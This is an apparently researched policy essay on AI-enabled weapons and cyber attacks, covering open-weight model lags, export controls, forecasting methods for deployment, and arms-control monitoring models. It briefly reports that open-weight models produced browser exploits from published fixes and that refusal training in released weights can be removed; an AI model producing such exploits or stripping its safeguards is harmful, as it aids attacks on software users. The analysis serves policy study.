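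Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested the same model, GLM-5.3, on the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, so anyone can study the fix to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, which most criminal gangs could afford. The victim would only have had to click once.

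It is less clear how much harm has followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) discusses "Black October", a wave of critical software flaws that came to light in October 2026. He doesn't think thefts from cryptocurrency companies are a good measure of new harm, because hackers were robbing those companies long before then. He adds that overworked security teams may be a sign that defenders are responding as they should.

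### Whether small actors can use AI at large scale

Experts used to doubt that armed groups and criminals could obtain and use AI. At a 2019 workshop summarised in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), participants worried about lone actors with AI tools, but took some comfort from these actors' "inability to apply them at large scale". The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) argued that AI weapons were "still not simple" for armies or armed groups to develop, because advanced models needed scarce hardware and a few companies controlled much of the technology. It still predicted that malicious actors would eventually find a way.

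The older view has held up so far for drones. The 235 West African attacks took place over about 38 months, roughly six a month. Ukraine's confirmed drone strikes in 2025 averaged about 94 an hour, enough to match the West African total in two and a half hours. ACLED counts incidents, which may involve several drones, and some attacks in remote areas go unreported, but no plausible correction would close the gap. The West African drones also appear to have had human pilots. The Houthis come closest to meeting the conditions for deploying AI-guided drones at scale, since they have territory, workshops and a state sponsor.

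The view is out of date for cyber attacks, which don't require pilots or smuggling routes. One criminal with a coding tool attacked 17 organisations. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a long attack attempt in a simulated network cost $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the lower price, a thousand attempts would cost about $1,190.

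Even if a small actor can cheaply launch a thousand attacks, many will fail against well-defended targets. AISI's simulated attack on a company network had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 completed about 11 steps on average, even with no defenders responding. Newer models do better, but not by enough to change this. Poorly defended organisations, such as small hospitals and town councils, are at greater risk.

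The argument that scarce hardware keeps armed groups from using AI has also weakened. A group that wants to use a model rather than train one can rent a server. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of the leading models within a year.

### What the open-weight lag measures

The lag between closed and open-weight models is one measure of how fast AI capabilities spread. A company can monitor a closed model and ban people who misuse it. But once a company releases a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the company can't take the copies back.

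Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind that estimate. On an index that combines several cyber tests, GLM-5.3 scored 160, which put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March (157), and GPT-5.5, released in April (162). They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. On general ability the lag is shorter, as Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

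| What the researchers compared | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber ability, open-weight models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Cyber ability, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber ability, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Lee and Barry |
| General ability, average since January 2026, published in May | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |

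The cyber figures measure the gap from different dates, so they do not show that it narrowed and then widened again. AISI counts from the release of the open-weight model, while Lee and Barry count back from October, when GLM-5.3 had already been out for a while.

Suppose a closed model first gains some ability in month *T*, and an open-weight model matches it *L* months later. A group that relies on open-weight models could use the ability in an attack at about *T* + *L* + *A*, where *A* is the time the group needs to obtain equipment, adapt the model and practise. The lag between the models doesn't include *A*, which may be only a few days for cyber operations. *A* is probably much longer for drones, since the FLA first attacked with ordinary piloted drones ten months after its training course.

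An attack can also come earlier than this sum suggests. The criminal who extorted 17 organisations used a closed model, so did not have to wait for an open one. The lag is therefore better understood as the time defenders have before people can use an ability without any company's supervision. AISI similarly describes the gap as preparation time, and it cautions against generalising from its cyber tests to other abilities.

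The lag is a poor predictor of when armed groups will use AI to guide drones. Developers have released suitable small vision models, such as the YOLO family, for free for about a decade, so *L* is close to zero, yet most armed groups still fly drones by hand. Their main obstacles are hardware, skills and testing, and many of them don't need AI for the attacks they want to carry out.

### Rules that reach actors who sign no treaties

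Governments can't sign an arms control treaty with JNIM, but they can act on the states, companies and smugglers that supply it. The usual model is UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004 after investigators uncovered the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's trade in nuclear technology. It binds all UN members, including those that haven't joined the relevant treaties. They must refuse to support non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, make such attempts a crime, secure related materials and control their export.

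UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already applies to some drones, because it covers unmanned systems specially designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. That includes a drone built to spray nerve agent, but not a quadcopter carrying a grenade. A similar resolution on autonomous weapons could require every state to secure its stocks of them and to prosecute anyone who supplies them to armed groups.

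Such a resolution would be harder to apply than Resolution 1540, because few people have an innocent reason to buy plutonium, while millions buy cameras, motors and small computers. A customs officer can't tell from a circuit board whether its software selects targets. The committee that oversees Resolution 1540 collects national reports and arranges assistance, but it can't punish a state that does nothing.

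States also disagree about which groups deserve support. After the battle in which the FLA first used its attack drones, Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso complained to the Security Council that Ukraine was sponsoring terrorism. A permanent member that favours an armed group could veto a strict resolution.

Export controls on components work best against one group with known supply routes. In November 2026 the Security Council unanimously agreed on measures against the Houthis' weapons production (Kossaify 2026, *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone and missile production*). The focus on production makes sense because more than 80 percent of the Houthi-bound goods that authorities seized in 2024 and 2025 were materials for making weapons, according to a Century Foundation database that EconoTimes cites in *Arms Seizure Data Point to Houthi Shift Toward Local Weapons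 Assembly*.

*Dramatic speedboat raid in Bab Al Mandeb strait halts weapons shipment* (Aldroubi, 2026) reports that attempts to smuggle components to the Houthis were increasing in July, when pro-government forces intercepted a boat. The Houthis may have turned to parts because finished missiles are easier to spot, though seizures show only what inspectors caught. *The supply chains and gaps in export controls* (Gornall, 2026) describes how weak controls make it easier for the group to build missiles.

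Sanctions did not keep ordinary commercial electronics out of Russian drones, and an armed group needs far fewer components. The chip controls that great powers use against each other target data centres, but drone guidance runs on much simpler hardware. Component controls can usefully raise a group's costs and delay its projects, but they are unlikely to stop a determined buyer with a state sponsor.

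Governments could also place duties on sellers. Karen Allen, a researcher quoted in London Politica's *Drones and the Future of African Warfare*, suggests registering shop-bought drones, as some countries do with mobile phones, and flagging large consignments bound for conflict areas. Flagging seems more promising because a large order is easier to notice than a single purchase, although a smuggler can split an order. Both measures would cost money that poorer governments may prefer to spend elsewhere. Manufacturers can program drones to stay out of certain areas, but skilled users can remove the restriction. In January 2025 the largest maker, DJI, stopped blocking flights in restricted zones in the United States and began warning pilots instead.

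Developers of closed AI models can check who their customers are, watch for weapons work and close accounts. The Yemeni case shows that such controls don't stop everyone. Developers of open-weight models can act only before release, by testing for dangerous abilities, withholding the weights or training the model to refuse. Users can often undo that training. A law in one country would not bind a developer in another. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes a June warning from the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep powerful hacking AI from malicious users. If the agencies are right, duties on developers can still give people time to repair software.

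Armed groups can also pledge to limit their weapons. Since 2000 the Swiss organisation Geneva Call has persuaded dozens of them to sign a written pledge to renounce antipersonnel mines and accept monitoring. The main rebel movement in southern Sudan signed in 2001, which made it easier for the Sudanese government to join the Mine Ban Treaty two years later. A pledge on AI could adopt the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

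Such a pledge appeals most to groups that want international recognition or hope to govern. JNIM has less reason to sign, and a criminal gang has none. A group may also find it easy to renounce a weapon it doesn't have. Governments often dislike these talks because they fear that negotiating makes rebels look legitimate. The talks can also be a legal risk in the United States, where the Supreme Court in 2010 upheld a law that can make it a crime even to train a listed terrorist group in international law.

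## How to assess whether large-scale deployment is near

There appears to be no standard published method for judging whether an army or armed group is about to deploy AI at scale. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative Research Agenda* includes among its open questions how to track AI progress and which milestones should change policy.

Methods exist for related problems. *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* (Stiles and Netessine, 2025) offers a framework for organisations that want to adopt AI, but it requires inside knowledge that a foreign analyst lacks. Defence ministries rate the readiness of new technology from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in operations), but *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) finds AI harder to rate than older technology because a model can give wrong answers without warning. Intelligence agencies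 watch for signs that an attack is coming, a practice called "indications and warning".

An analyst can combine these practices by defining the event, listing the conditions it requires, choosing an indicator and a source for each condition, finding the condition that is still missing, estimating a probability, and testing the method on past cases. This method is a synthesis, and nobody has shown that it predicts deployment well.

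### Defining the event

In August 1969 American intelligence had to judge whether the Soviet Union would try to destroy China's nuclear capabilities within a month. Fisk used this case in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* to compare methods of warning. Because the question specified an actor, an act and a deadline, everyone could agree a month later that the answer was no. A question such as "Will AI weapons soon be widespread?" specifies none of these, so nobody could settle it.

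A question about deployment also needs to specify how many weapons are used and what role people play. One example is whether Ukraine's armed forces will, in at least one month before the end of 2027, launch 10,000 or more drones that find and strike vehicles without a person confirming the target. Ten thousand is about 5 percent of the drones Ukraine used each month in 2025, which is too many for a trial. If the question didn't mention confirmation, it would also count drones that lock on to a target the pilot has chosen, and Ukraine may already have launched 10,000 of those in a month.

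*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) observes that there is no accepted standard for classing a weapon as fully autonomous, so analysts have to define their own test for the human role. One workable test is whether anyone saw the particular target before the drone attacked it. For targeting software, the measure should be how many headquarters use it daily.

### Conditions, indicators and their faults

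Large-scale use requires a military need, adequate performance, production, trained units and permission.

| Condition | Indicator | Source | Common fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Heavy jamming, shortage of pilots | Soldiers' accounts | The army may choose another remedy |
| Performance | Hits by drones without a radio link | Wreckage, strike videos, trials | Makers publish their successes |
| Production | Deliveries, repeat orders | Contracts, customs data, satellite images | Many parts also have civilian uses |
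| Trained units | New courses, trades and manuals | Ministry notices, job advertisements | Manuals may come after use |
| Permission | Approval for purchase, rules of engagement | Laws, directives, procurement registers | Rules of engagement are often secret |

Budgets show what a government intends to buy, but they often include software in the cost of an aircraft or a headquarters, and they leave out secret programmes. A contract with quantities and delivery dates is better evidence, but it may not show how the buyer will use the weapon. Yaylali, in *STM secures first European export of Kargu and Alpagu loitering munitions*, reports that the Turkish company STM sold both weapons to an unnamed European NATO country, which will mount them on armoured vehicles. The sale doesn't establish whether a soldier will confirm each target.

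Demonstrations are weaker evidence than contracts are that large-scale deployment is near. The Pentagon set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. War on the Rocks distinguishes proving a real capability from merely fielding systems faster than the Pentagon can adopt them at scale.

Customs records show imports of cameras, motors and small computers, but consumer drones contain the same parts, and smugglers send them through third countries. A rise in imports may also reflect a shift away from AI. An army that buys a lot of fibre-optic cable is making more drones, but it is avoiding jamming by controlling them through the cable instead of with AI.

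Satellite images have shown the growth of the complex at Alabuga, in Tatarstan, where Russia builds its Geran-2 attack drones. Such images are useful for monitoring large factories, launch sites and ships, but much less useful for quadcopters, which people can assemble in a basement. They show nothing about software.

Wreckage shows that someone used the weapon. Technicians can identify the processor and camera and check for a radio. But fire or encryption may prevent them from reading the software, and drones that failed are more likely to survive intact than drones that exploded on a target.

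Serial numbers on wreckage can also help estimate how many units have been made. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians used numbers from captured tanks to estimate that Germany built 327 tanks in August 1942. Conventional intelligence had put the figure at 1,550, and German records later showed 342. If numbering starts at 1 and has no gaps, and the highest of *k* recovered numbers is *m*, the estimated total is *m* + *m*/*k* − 1. For example, if the highest number on 20 recovered guidance modules were 4,000, the estimated total would be about 4,200. A manufacturer can defeat the method by numbering its products at random.

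New training courses and military trades suggest that an army expects to keep a weapon, but their absence is weaker evidence against deployment. According to Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline*, India deployed its AI air-defence network Akashteer in 2024 before it had finished writing the procedures. Some soldiers also adopt AI tools without official approval, which Perry World House calls "shadow" use.

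Incident databases repeat the faults of the news reports they collect. OECD's *AI-Powered KARGU Drones Deployed and Exported for Lethal Military Use* (2025) classes a report on the Kargu as a "hazard" although the report described no specific harm. Counting such entries as attacks would overstate the use of the weapon. The count may also rise only because more journalists are covering the subject.

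An analyst who has an indicator for each condition can look for the condition that is missing. In the Ukrainian example, the need is clear, the factories make millions of drones, and the army has a drone branch. Six companies' systems passed official tests in September 2026, but that doesn't show they work in combat, and some people in the field cite legal barriers. The most informative news would therefore be combat results or permission to strike without confirmation, while more news about jamming would add little.

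How long it takes to meet a missing condition depends on the actor. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager* contrasts Ukrainian volunteers, who can field useful military AI software in weeks, with many parts of the Pentagon, which often struggle to do so.

### Why autonomy often leaves no trace

A drone that can attack only after its pilot confirms the target may have the same airframe, camera and processor as one that can attack without confirmation. The only difference may be a setting that someone changed before take-off. Behaviour in flight is not conclusive either, since a drone without a radio may be searching for targets or flying to fixed coordinates.

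Manufacturers have a reason to exaggerate their weapons' autonomy, because it attracts buyers and investors, and a reason to deny it when it brings legal trouble. For example, in April 2020 the Turkish trade outlet C4Defence (2020) promoted the "autonomous precision hit" of STM's Kargu-2, a quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. A year later, a UN panel reported that drones or autonomous weapons had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating forces in Libya, as quoted in Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The panel named the Kargu-2 and said such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

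STM denied that the drone had attacked autonomously. According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish official İsmail Demir said the procedure for giving the final order was clear. The panel's wording describes what the weapon could do but doesn't establish which mode anyone used. Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently asked questions*, still online in 2025, acknowledged there were no verified reports of a weapon choosing and attacking a target without human approval. The group campaigns against such weapons, so it would have strong reason to publicise a confirmed case.

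An advertisement is weak evidence when the company would probably have published it even if the claim were false. Suppose a company would advertise autonomy 90 percent of the time if its drone had it and 75 percent of the time if it didn't. The advertisement is then only 1.2 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false.

### What weapons inventories have counted

The most thorough public inventory of military systems with autonomous functions is almost ten years old. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), catalogued 381 systems. It concentrated on twelve large arms-producing countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, and was not meant to be complete. It included any system with at least one autonomous function in movement, targeting,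 intelligence, working with other systems, or monitoring its own condition. More than half of the systems were unarmed.

They tried to find three independent sources for each system and colour-coded what they found by reliability. For practical reasons, they left out guided munitions, such as cruise missiles and torpedoes.

Of the 381 systems, 154 used autonomy for some part of targeting. Forty-nine of these, mostly defences against incoming projectiles, could attack without a person's direct involvement. Fifty only advised a human operator, and 24 were surveillance systems, almost all unarmed. For the remaining 31, a fifth of the 154, Boulanin and Verbruggen couldn't tell whether the system could attack by itself.

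The political scientist Heather Roff built a narrower database, described by the Future of Life Institute. It covered 284 deployed weapon systems, all from major manufacturers in the five largest arms-exporting countries, so it excluded Israel and Turkey. She recorded whether each system had any of about 20 capabilities, such as navigation, target identification and firing.

Campaign groups run the current databases. The Future of Life Institute maintains Autonomous Weapons Watch, and *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), also from the institute, warns that few accounts of their use have been independently verified. Automated Decision Research, the research team of Stop Killer Robots, monitors both existing weapons and those that makers have only announced (Stop Killer Robots, *Research and monitoring*), so counting every entry as a deployed weapon would overstate deployment.

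Simmons-Edler and colleagues class 14 of the 26 systems on their list as deployed. These include the Geran-2, which Russia launches by the thousand, and the Uran-9, a robotic ground vehicle that did badly in a trial in Syria and has never become common. Inventories of this kind list types of weapon without showing how many of each an army uses, so they can help to establish performance but not deployment at scale.

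### From evidence to a probability

*Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, a 1972 paper by the CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick, describes a way to combine scattered signs into one estimate. The analyst starts with the odds of the event and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence. The ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the event is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it if the event isn't.

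The figures in this calculation for the Ukrainian example are invented. Suppose one in five comparable weapons reached large-scale use within about a year of passing official trials. The starting probability is 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. The army then places a large order with delivery dates. Suppose such orders appear in 60 percent of cases where deployment followed and 15 percent of cases where it didn't, a ratio of 4. Multiplying the starting odds by 4 gives odds of 1 to 1, or a probability of 50 percent.

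Next, an army school opens a course for crews of the new drone. Taken alone, this would be three times as likely if deployment were coming as if it were not. But an army that has ordered drones usually trains people to fly them, so the course adds less evidence once the order is known. If the analyst judges the ratio to be 1.5 given the order, the odds become 1.5 to 1 and the probability 60 percent. Treating the course as independent evidence would have given odds of 3 to 1, or 75 percent.

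A second calculation multiplies the probabilities of the conditions. If the need is certain and the other four conditions are independent, each with an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 percent. A plan can therefore be unlikely to succeed even when each of its steps is likely to.

The conditions are rarely independent, though. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a study of the US military based partly on interviews, finds wide-ranging barriers to AI in peacetime or a limited war, but predicts that a total war with an equal opponent would reduce most of them. Suppose such a war has a 50 percent chance of happening, and each condition has a 95 percent chance of holding if it happens and 65 percent if it doesn't. Each condition still has an 80 percent chance overall, but because they tend to hold or fail together, the chance of all four is about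 50 percent, compared with 41 percent if they were independent. Dependence can also lower the chance, for example if a drone capable enough to work needs a computer that is too scarce for mass production. With four conditions at 80 percent each, the chance that all of them hold can be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent.

The two calculations use much of the same evidence, so the analyst shouldn't multiply their results. They are more useful as a check on each other. If one gives 60 percent and the other 41, the analyst should reconsider at least one of the underlying judgements.

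Zlotnick warned about several problems that arithmetic can't solve. Evidence ages, so a two-year-old order with no deliveries should count for less than it once did. Analysts also tend to distrust reports that contradict what they already believe. And "no deployment" covers several situations, including a large trial. An army planning only a trial will also sign contracts, open courses and publish videos, so it's hard to tell a trial from routine use by these signs. An order to replace drones that units have used up is better evidence of routine use.

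### Testing the method on past cases

A fair test uses only the evidence available at the time. Zlotnick proposed replaying old crises in this way, using the ratios analysts would have chosen before they knew the outcome. The test also has to include cases where nothing happened. In most weeks nothing changes, so an analyst who always predicts no change will usually be right but will miss every surprise.

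Long-range forecasts of military technology can be fairly accurate. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about technology in 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists and technologists rated how far each had come true, and the average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about information technology and sensing scored 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles scored 0.65.

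Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if the technology had passed qualification tests, was on sale, or was in use, even as an experiment. They didn't require wide use, because armies often wait for a military need before they field a weapon. They recommend forecasting readiness and use separately. They also didn't count important technologies that the forecasters had missed. Predicting dates is much harder. An earlier study they cite found that only 14 percent of technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead came true near the predicted time.

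An analyst who relied on announcements would have judged Replicator, the American programme that missed its target, more likely to be deployed at scale than Ukraine's guidance modules. The modules had less official publicity, but front-line units could order them to meet an immediate need. Two cases are too few to set likelihood ratios, but they suggest giving more weight to repeat purchases than to official plans.

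With more cases, the analyst can score the estimates by averaging the squared differences between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If one event in five happens, someone who says 20 percent every time scores 0.16, so a method is worth using only if it scores lower.

### Armed groups and criminals

An armed group has no public budget and seldom needs a lawyer's permission. Instead of looking for permission, the analyst should check whether the group has access to a sponsor or supplier, and whether it has a safe place to work. The useful sources are seized shipments, wreckage, reports of foreign instructors, and the group's own videos, which are propaganda and leave out the failures.

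The threshold for large-scale deployment should depend on the actor. Ten thousand drones a month would be far too high for the Sahel, where armed groups carried out about six recorded drone attacks a month. Fifty AI-guided attacks a month by one group would be a large change there. Warning time may also be short, as the FLA went from a training course to its first drone attacks in about ten months.

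Criminals who attack computer networks may not need a shipment that could be seized, and may be able to use a model almost as soon as they get it. The main evidence comes from victims and from AI companies that detect misuse. It often arrives after the attacks have begun and includes little about the use of open-weight models. Testing what the newest open-weight model can do may therefore give more warning than incident reports.

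### Using the estimate to time or trigger limits

Negotiators can compare the time left before deployment with the time they need. States began discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2013 and had adopted only non-binding texts by September 2026. If the estimated chance of large-scale use within a year is 60 percent, a new treaty will probably come too late to prevent it, so a quick declaration on use may be the better first step. If the missing condition will take years to meet, states still have time to negotiate a ban before armies depend on the weapon.

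Preparing a limit can be sensible even when deployment is unlikely. Let *C* be the loss from preparing a limit that proves unnecessary and *L* the loss from having none when deployment comes. Preparation is worthwhile if the probability of deployment is above *C*/(*C* + *L*). If *L* is five times *C*, the threshold is one in six, or about 17 percent, which is already below the 20 percent starting estimate in the Ukrainian example. Governments will disagree about the size of these losses, especially if some expect to benefit from the weapon.

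States could also write a trigger into an agreement, so that a duty begins when a specified event occurs. The London Naval Treaty of 1936 limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but raised the limit to 16 if Japan or another naval power failed to accept it by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose. A trigger in an agreement on AI weapons could instead tighten restrictions.

An observable event would be a better trigger for treaty obligations than an estimated probability, because each government could dispute the analyst's figures. One such event is official approval to buy more than 10,000 drones that can attack without human confirmation. The consequence could depend on the strength of the evidence. Manufacturers' claims alone shouldn't trigger any obligation, a published order might oblige the parties to meet within 60 days, and confirmed use in large numbers would bring into force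 a cap they had negotiated in advance.

A state might avoid a trigger by ordering 9,900 drones when the threshold is 10,000, splitting a purchase between two ministries, or installing the autonomous mode later as a software update. Secret deployment would go unnoticed without some form of inspection. A trigger that depends on reluctant governments may also never operate. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, can't enter into force until 44 listed states have ratified it, and some still haven't.

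A trigger can also change the behaviour the analyst is trying to predict. Zlotnick gives the example of President Kennedy's warnings in 1962 against Soviet missiles in Cuba. A careless analyst might have taken them as a sign that missiles were coming, although Kennedy meant them to keep the missiles out. Similarly, announcing a future cap might persuade a government to hold back, or to buy as many drones as it can before the cap applies. Counting existing stocks towards the cap would remove much of the reason to rush.

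## Why states resist the monitoring an agreement needs

A cap or trigger in an agreement on AI weapons works only if each state can find out what the others are building, and governments have seldom let foreigners look that closely. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, see this reluctance as the main obstacle to arms control. They note that the world spent about 2.2 percent of its output on armed forces in 2016, even though rivals could often have negotiated the same settlement without paying for the weapons. The usual explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete because a state that keeps its promise could prove it by opening its bases and factories.

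Coe and Vaynman argue that states resist monitoring because inspectors would learn too much. An inspector who checks that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state could exploit the information in a war or an arms race. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. When it is severe, no amount of monitoring satisfies both states.

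### How much monitoring it takes to deter cheating

The model has two states that dispute something they can divide, such as territory. State B might arm, and state A wants to prevent it. In each period, A attacks B, builds up its own forces against B, or offers B a share of what they dispute. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. It can then pay for a secret effort to arm, which may take several periods to succeed. Once B has the new weapons, A knows about them and has to offer B more to avoid a conflict.

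An arms control deal gives B a better share in return for not arming. If A catches B cheating, the better offers stop and the two states return to rivalry. B has no reason to cheat as long as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ(*Wn* − *Vp*)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a gain in the next period is worth today, as a fraction | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance per period that a secret effort to arm succeeds | 0.1 or 0.3 |
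| τ | Chance per period that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded | To be found |
| *S* | Surplus: what the two states together gain from the deal, compared with what follows if it collapses | 1.5 |
| *k* | What one period of effort costs B | 0.05 |
| *Wn* | What B can expect once it has the new weapons | *Wn* − *Vp* = 3 |
| *Vp* | What B can expect if A catches and punishes it | |

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from new weapons minus the cost of the effort. The left-hand side is the surplus multiplied by the chance that cheating ends the deal. Cheating ends the deal if the effort succeeds or if A detects it first.

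The values in the table are invented. The disputed issue is worth 1 per period, so all present and future periods together are worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10. If arming succeeds with probability 0.1 per period, the temptation is 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 − 0.05, or 0.22. The expected loss is 1.35 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), which reaches 0.22 when τ is about 0.07. A therefore has to detect a secret effort with a probability of about 7 percent per period. If arming succeeds with probability 0.3, the temptation grows to 0.76 and detection has to reach about 38 percent. (The example holds *S* fixed, although in the full model faster arming would also change what the states expect without a deal.)

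A secret effort with a 0.1 probability of success in each period takes ten periods on average to succeed, while one with a probability of 0.3 takes just over three. At the higher probability, A has fewer periods in which to notice the effort, so its monitoring must be more likely to detect it in each one.

A battleship took years to build, but an army that already has drones with cameras and processors may need only weeks to add an autonomous mode, and it can then send the update to thousands of drones in a day. If λ is 0.5 in the example, detection has to reach 93 percent per period. If λ is above about 0.52, even certain detection is not enough, because B will probably be armed before A can respond. Coe and Vaynman exclude this case by assuming that periods are short and that little arming can happen before A reacts, which is reasonable for warships but doubtful for software.

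Negotiators could respond by limiting something that changes more slowly, such as the number of drones an army holds, or by setting a looser limit. Coe and Vaynman point out that holding a state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to zero, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance of power less if the state already had a hundred.

Coe and Vaynman also assume in their model that A never accuses an innocent B. They acknowledge that frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, since B might be punished even if it complies. False alarms seem likely when military software resembles civilian software.

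### How much the inspectors may learn

A second condition applies when B admits inspectors. B could expel them and then arm openly. A could use what they have learned to attack B or to out-arm it. The deal has to be worth at least as much to each state as its best betrayal, and the two betrayals together can't be worth more than there is to divide:

1 + δ*Wo* − *k* + δ[λ*Wn* + (1 − λ)*Vc*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

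*Wo* is what A can expect from a conflict while B is open to inspection, and *Vc* is what B can expect without a deal. The 1 stands for the current period, which passes before A can act. More intrusive monitoring raises *Wo*, so this condition sets a maximum level of monitoring, while the first condition sets a minimum.

Suppose A and B are dividing a total of 10. Without a deal, A expects 6.5 and B expects 2, but B would expect 5 once armed. If arming succeeds with probability 0.1, a deal is possible only if the inspectors' information improves A's prospects in a conflict by at most about 1.26. If the probability is 0.3, the limit falls to about 0.66. Faster arming therefore increases the monitoring an agreement needs while reducing the amount B can accept.

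Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Their result also means that refusing inspection is poor evidence of guilt. In their online appendix, they note that B refuses inspection even when everyone knows it is arming, so it can't be trying to hide that. It refuses because it wants to avoid giving A an advantage in a conflict.

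### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three sets of negotiations. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes by 1996, but still obstructed international inspectors. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide.

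Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted inspections and the 2003 war would have been avoided. The first claim is well supported by recordings of Saddam's meetings, in which officials discussed the danger inspections posed to the regime. The second is less certain because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and some officials might have wanted a war even after a clean inspection.

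Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces. To verify limits on air forces, inspectors would have had to visit civilian aircraft factories, which could switch to making bombers. Britain refused inspections, partly because its stocks of war material were so low that it relied on keeping them secret. British ministers feared that if France saw how low the stocks were, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

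The Cold War case study compares failed arms talks with similar ones that succeeded. An American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, but the two superpowers limited their missiles in 1972, after satellites made it possible to count silos. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet medium-range missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections of its own factories. The INF Treaty of 1987 allowed much narrower inspections. Inspectors could use a sensor at a factory gate to check whether a departing missile was banned, without learning the design of permitted missiles. Fujimoto and Benz observe that there is no comparable test for AI.

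These three settings account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending, since rivals might have kept arming for other reasons. The evidence also consists largely of what officials said about inspections, and a government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can cite spying as a more acceptable reason to refuse it.

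### Telling military use from civilian use

Some technologies create a worse trade-off than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference with two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily observers can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on how the technology looks, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert the civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on its cost.

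Low distinguishability means inspectors have to look more closely, and high integration means they learn more about things outside the agreement when they do. An inspector at a nuclear plant finds out little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector at a drone factory might learn about many military and commercial products.

Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. Some of these technologies changed over time, so there are 29 cases in total.

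| Military use | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish from civilian use | Long-range missiles since 1970. Best prospects for agreement | Warships, aircraft, artillery. States relied on their own intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology. States accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements |

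The bottom-right corner of the table, called the "dead zone", contains five cases, including motor vehicles and modern biotechnology. The only agreement covering any of them is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system.

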